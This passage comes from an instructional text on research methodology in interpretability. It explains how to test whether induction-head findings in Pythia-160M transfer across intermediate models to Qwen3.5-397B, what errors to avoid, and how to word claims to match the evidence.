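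If the same calculation gives 70–90% across copies of the original model trained with different random seeds, then 79% is within the range expected for that model.

### From Pythia-160M to Qwen3.5-397B

Suppose a researcher has found that Pythia-160M continues repeated pairs of random tokens, and that disabling its induction heads destroys this ability. She wants to claim that softmax attention heads serve the same function in Qwen3.5-397B. The details of Qwen3.5-397B come from the model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team.

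| | Pythia-160M | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 softmax attention | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 gated softmax attention |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | 32 query heads share 2 sets |
| Feed-forward layers | Dense | 512 routed experts, 10 active per token, plus 1 shared expert |
| Order within a block | Attention and feed-forward side by side | Feed-forward after attention or recurrence |
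| Training data | Mostly English text | Text in many languages, and images |
| Training objective | Next token | Several future tokens |
| Post-training | None | Yes |

No single model connects the two. The chain below is about as close as public models allow.

| Models | Main difference | Other differences | Result that would stop the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds of Pythia-160M | Chance | None | In several seeds, the selected heads matter no more than random ones |
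| Pythia 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Size | Depth, number of heads | The effect shrinks to that of random heads |
| Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B | No clean pair | Data, normalisation, block order, then windowed attention | The effect disappears in either OLMo model |
| Olmo 3 7B, Olmo Hybrid 7B | Recurrent layers | Number of heads, data mix, learning rate, position encoding | The hybrid still continues the pairs without its softmax heads |
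| Olmo Hybrid 7B, Qwen3.5-9B | No clean pair | Kind of recurrence and attention, data, images | The same |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 27B | Size | Depth | The effect shrinks to that of random heads |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 35B-A3B | No clean pair | Experts, depth, width, active parameters | The selected heads matter only with routing fixed |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before and after post-training | Post-training | None in the architecture | The effect disappears after post-training |
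| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 122B-A10B, 397B-A17B | Size | Number of experts | The rule selects no heads, or only heads that do not matter |

The most useful pair is Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept most of the recipe, but they also removed two of the 32 heads per layer, used a smoother learning-rate schedule and took the data mix from Olmo 3 32B. In the released model they dropped rotary position encoding during long-text training, so checkpoints from before that stage make a better comparison. Both models keep full attention in a quarter of their layers, so the comparison is between recurrence and sliding-window attention, not between recurrence and full attention in every layer.

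In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared this pair of models' loss on each token of ordinary text. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token, particularly nouns and other content words, but its advantage nearly vanished on tokens that completed a repeated phrase. The two models are therefore about equally good at the kind of copying that induction heads perform. This behavioural evidence is encouraging, but it does not show that they copy in the same way.

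Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled the attention layers in two other hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. This is causal evidence that those models need attention for retrieval, so the softmax heads probably matter in Olmo Hybrid too.

She could also convert a dense model into a hybrid, which holds more constant than comparing two released models. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) did this with Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 20 attention heads and replacing the other 492 with recurrent ones. Afterwards, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with five of the 492 recurrent heads. But the team kept those 20 because they mattered most in the original model, so the result is weak evidence about hybrids trained from scratch.

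Moving from Olmo Hybrid to Qwen3.5 changes the recurrent layer. In Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues double the strength of Gated DeltaNet's erasing step. Apart from the general decay, this multiplies the old content under a key of length 1 by $1-2\beta_t$ instead of $1-\beta_t$. With $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, Qwen3.5 can erase old content, while Olmo Hybrid can also reverse its sign. The attention layers differ too. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that Olmo Hybrid uses ordinary multi-head attention, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5's predecessor, gates its attention and normalises queries and keys.

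The effect of adding experts to the hybrid is just as hard to isolate, because the Qwen models also differ in depth and width. Qwen lists 64 layers and a width of 5,120 for the dense 27B model, but 40 layers and a width of 2,048 on the card for the 35B mixture of experts. Outside the Qwen family, *FLAME-MoE* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, with mixtures of experts at several scales and dense models trained with equal compute. She could use those models to test whether experts affect induction, but not whether they do so in a hybrid.

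The three steps without a clean pair are still worth testing. If the finding still holds after several changes at once, she has some evidence that none of them undermines it. If it no longer holds, she cannot tell which change was responsible.

Xu's 256-token test sequences fit easily into Olmo 3's 4,096-token window. To test retrieval from beyond the window, she also has to use longer prompts, with more than 4,096 tokens between the two occurrences. Pythia cannot process such prompts because it handles at most 2,048 tokens, so her original finding cannot support a claim about longer gaps.

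Even a good chain is a weak substitute for testing the target. If each of the nine steps had an independent 90% chance of preserving the finding, the finding would survive all of them only 39% of the time. The target, Qwen3.5-397B, has public parameters, and Qwen's sample commands run it on eight GPUs. Disabling heads needs no gradients or retraining, so she should run the final test on the target. The chain is still useful for predicting the result and for locating the cause of a failure.

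### Common errors

It is easy to tell when a similarity score needs a baseline, because the score stays high for pairs that should not match, as in the earlier example of CKA between untrained models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) shows better practice by reporting how many SAE features two versions of a sentence share alongside the overlap for randomly paired sentences. It then repeats the analysis on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap was lower in Llama, but the order of the main comparisons was the same, so a claim about the order has more support than one about the amount of overlap.

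If a small change in the proxy's learning rate reverses the conclusion, as it did when Wang and colleagues compared web datasets, the training settings are unsuitable. A researcher who trains her own proxy should therefore try at least two learning rates before relying on it.

Comparing a paper's description of a model with the developer's own documents can reveal wrong labels. Xu presents Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE as models that "factorize cleanly", so that comparing Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B isolates the training data and comparing OLMo 1B with OLMoE isolates the experts. OLMo 1B and OLMoE were supposedly both trained on DCLM, but Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) lists OLMo 1B's training data as Dolma, a different collection. The second pair therefore differs in data as well as experts, and OLMoE was also trained on about two trillion more tokens. Xu's observations about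 each model may still be right, but the comparison cannot show whether data or architecture caused the differences. Developers' descriptions can mislead too. NVIDIA describes the architecture of its compressed Qwen3.5-397B only as "an optimized transformer architecture", omitting the experts and the recurrent layers.

Changing something else along with the architecture can make the architecture's effect look larger than it is. On RULER, a benchmark for long texts, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the two models used different methods of adapting to long texts. When Merrill and colleagues tested the hybrid with Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9, which reduced the difference from 14.1 points to 6.0. Researchers can detect this error by reversing one change and measuring how much of the difference remains.

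Results on a toy task may not apply to ordinary text. Xu's prompts are random tokens, which make induction easy to measure but rarely occur in real use. The researcher can use Li and Merrill's method to check this by disabling the same heads on ordinary text and seeing whether the loss rises more on tokens that complete a repeated phrase than on other tokens. If it does not, her claim applies only to random sequences.

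### Wording claims of different strength

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. It studied two hybrids with fewer than a billion parameters, used a pure transformer as a control, and presented its results as evidence about those families and "hypotheses for larger-scale validation". Michalak and Abreu go further than their evidence when they write that retrieval depends exclusively on attention layers. Their experiments show that retrieval fails without attention, but a model may also need its recurrent layers, as Zeng and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-9B.

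The wordings below use the induction example. Each assumes that the researcher has obtained the evidence on the left.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| One model | "In Pythia-160M, disabling these heads prevented the model from continuing repeated pairs of random tokens. We tested no other model." |
| Several seeds and sizes | "The same rule found necessary heads in all ten runs of Pythia-160M and in three larger Pythia models. Their layers varied." |
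| Several architecture classes, but not the target | "The result held in two dense families and one hybrid. We expect it to hold in Qwen3.5-397B but have not tested it." |
| Failure at a step without a clean pair | "The result held in Qwen3.5-27B but not in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The models differ in depth and width as well as experts, so we cannot identify the cause." |
| A causal test on the target | "In the public version of Qwen3.5-397B, heads selected by our rule had 79% of the effect of the best set we found." |

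The last wording mentions the public version because users may be using a different one. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of the model, with a longer context and built-in tools. A test on the public parameters is strong evidence about the hosted model, but the tools and settings could change its behaviour. The researcher should also name the exact model size, since Qwen (2026) released eight under the Qwen3.5 name.

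For a closed model whose architecture is unknown, a researcher can report what the model does and make a conditional claim about the mechanism: "The product continued repeated pairs in our tests. Its developer has not disclosed the architecture, and we could not examine its internals. If it contains softmax attention layers, we expect heads in those layers to contribute to this ability, because they did in every open model we tested." She should not say how many heads contribute or which layers they are in. She also should not say that the product's correct answers confirm the mechanism, because a recurrent model can continue repeated pairs too.
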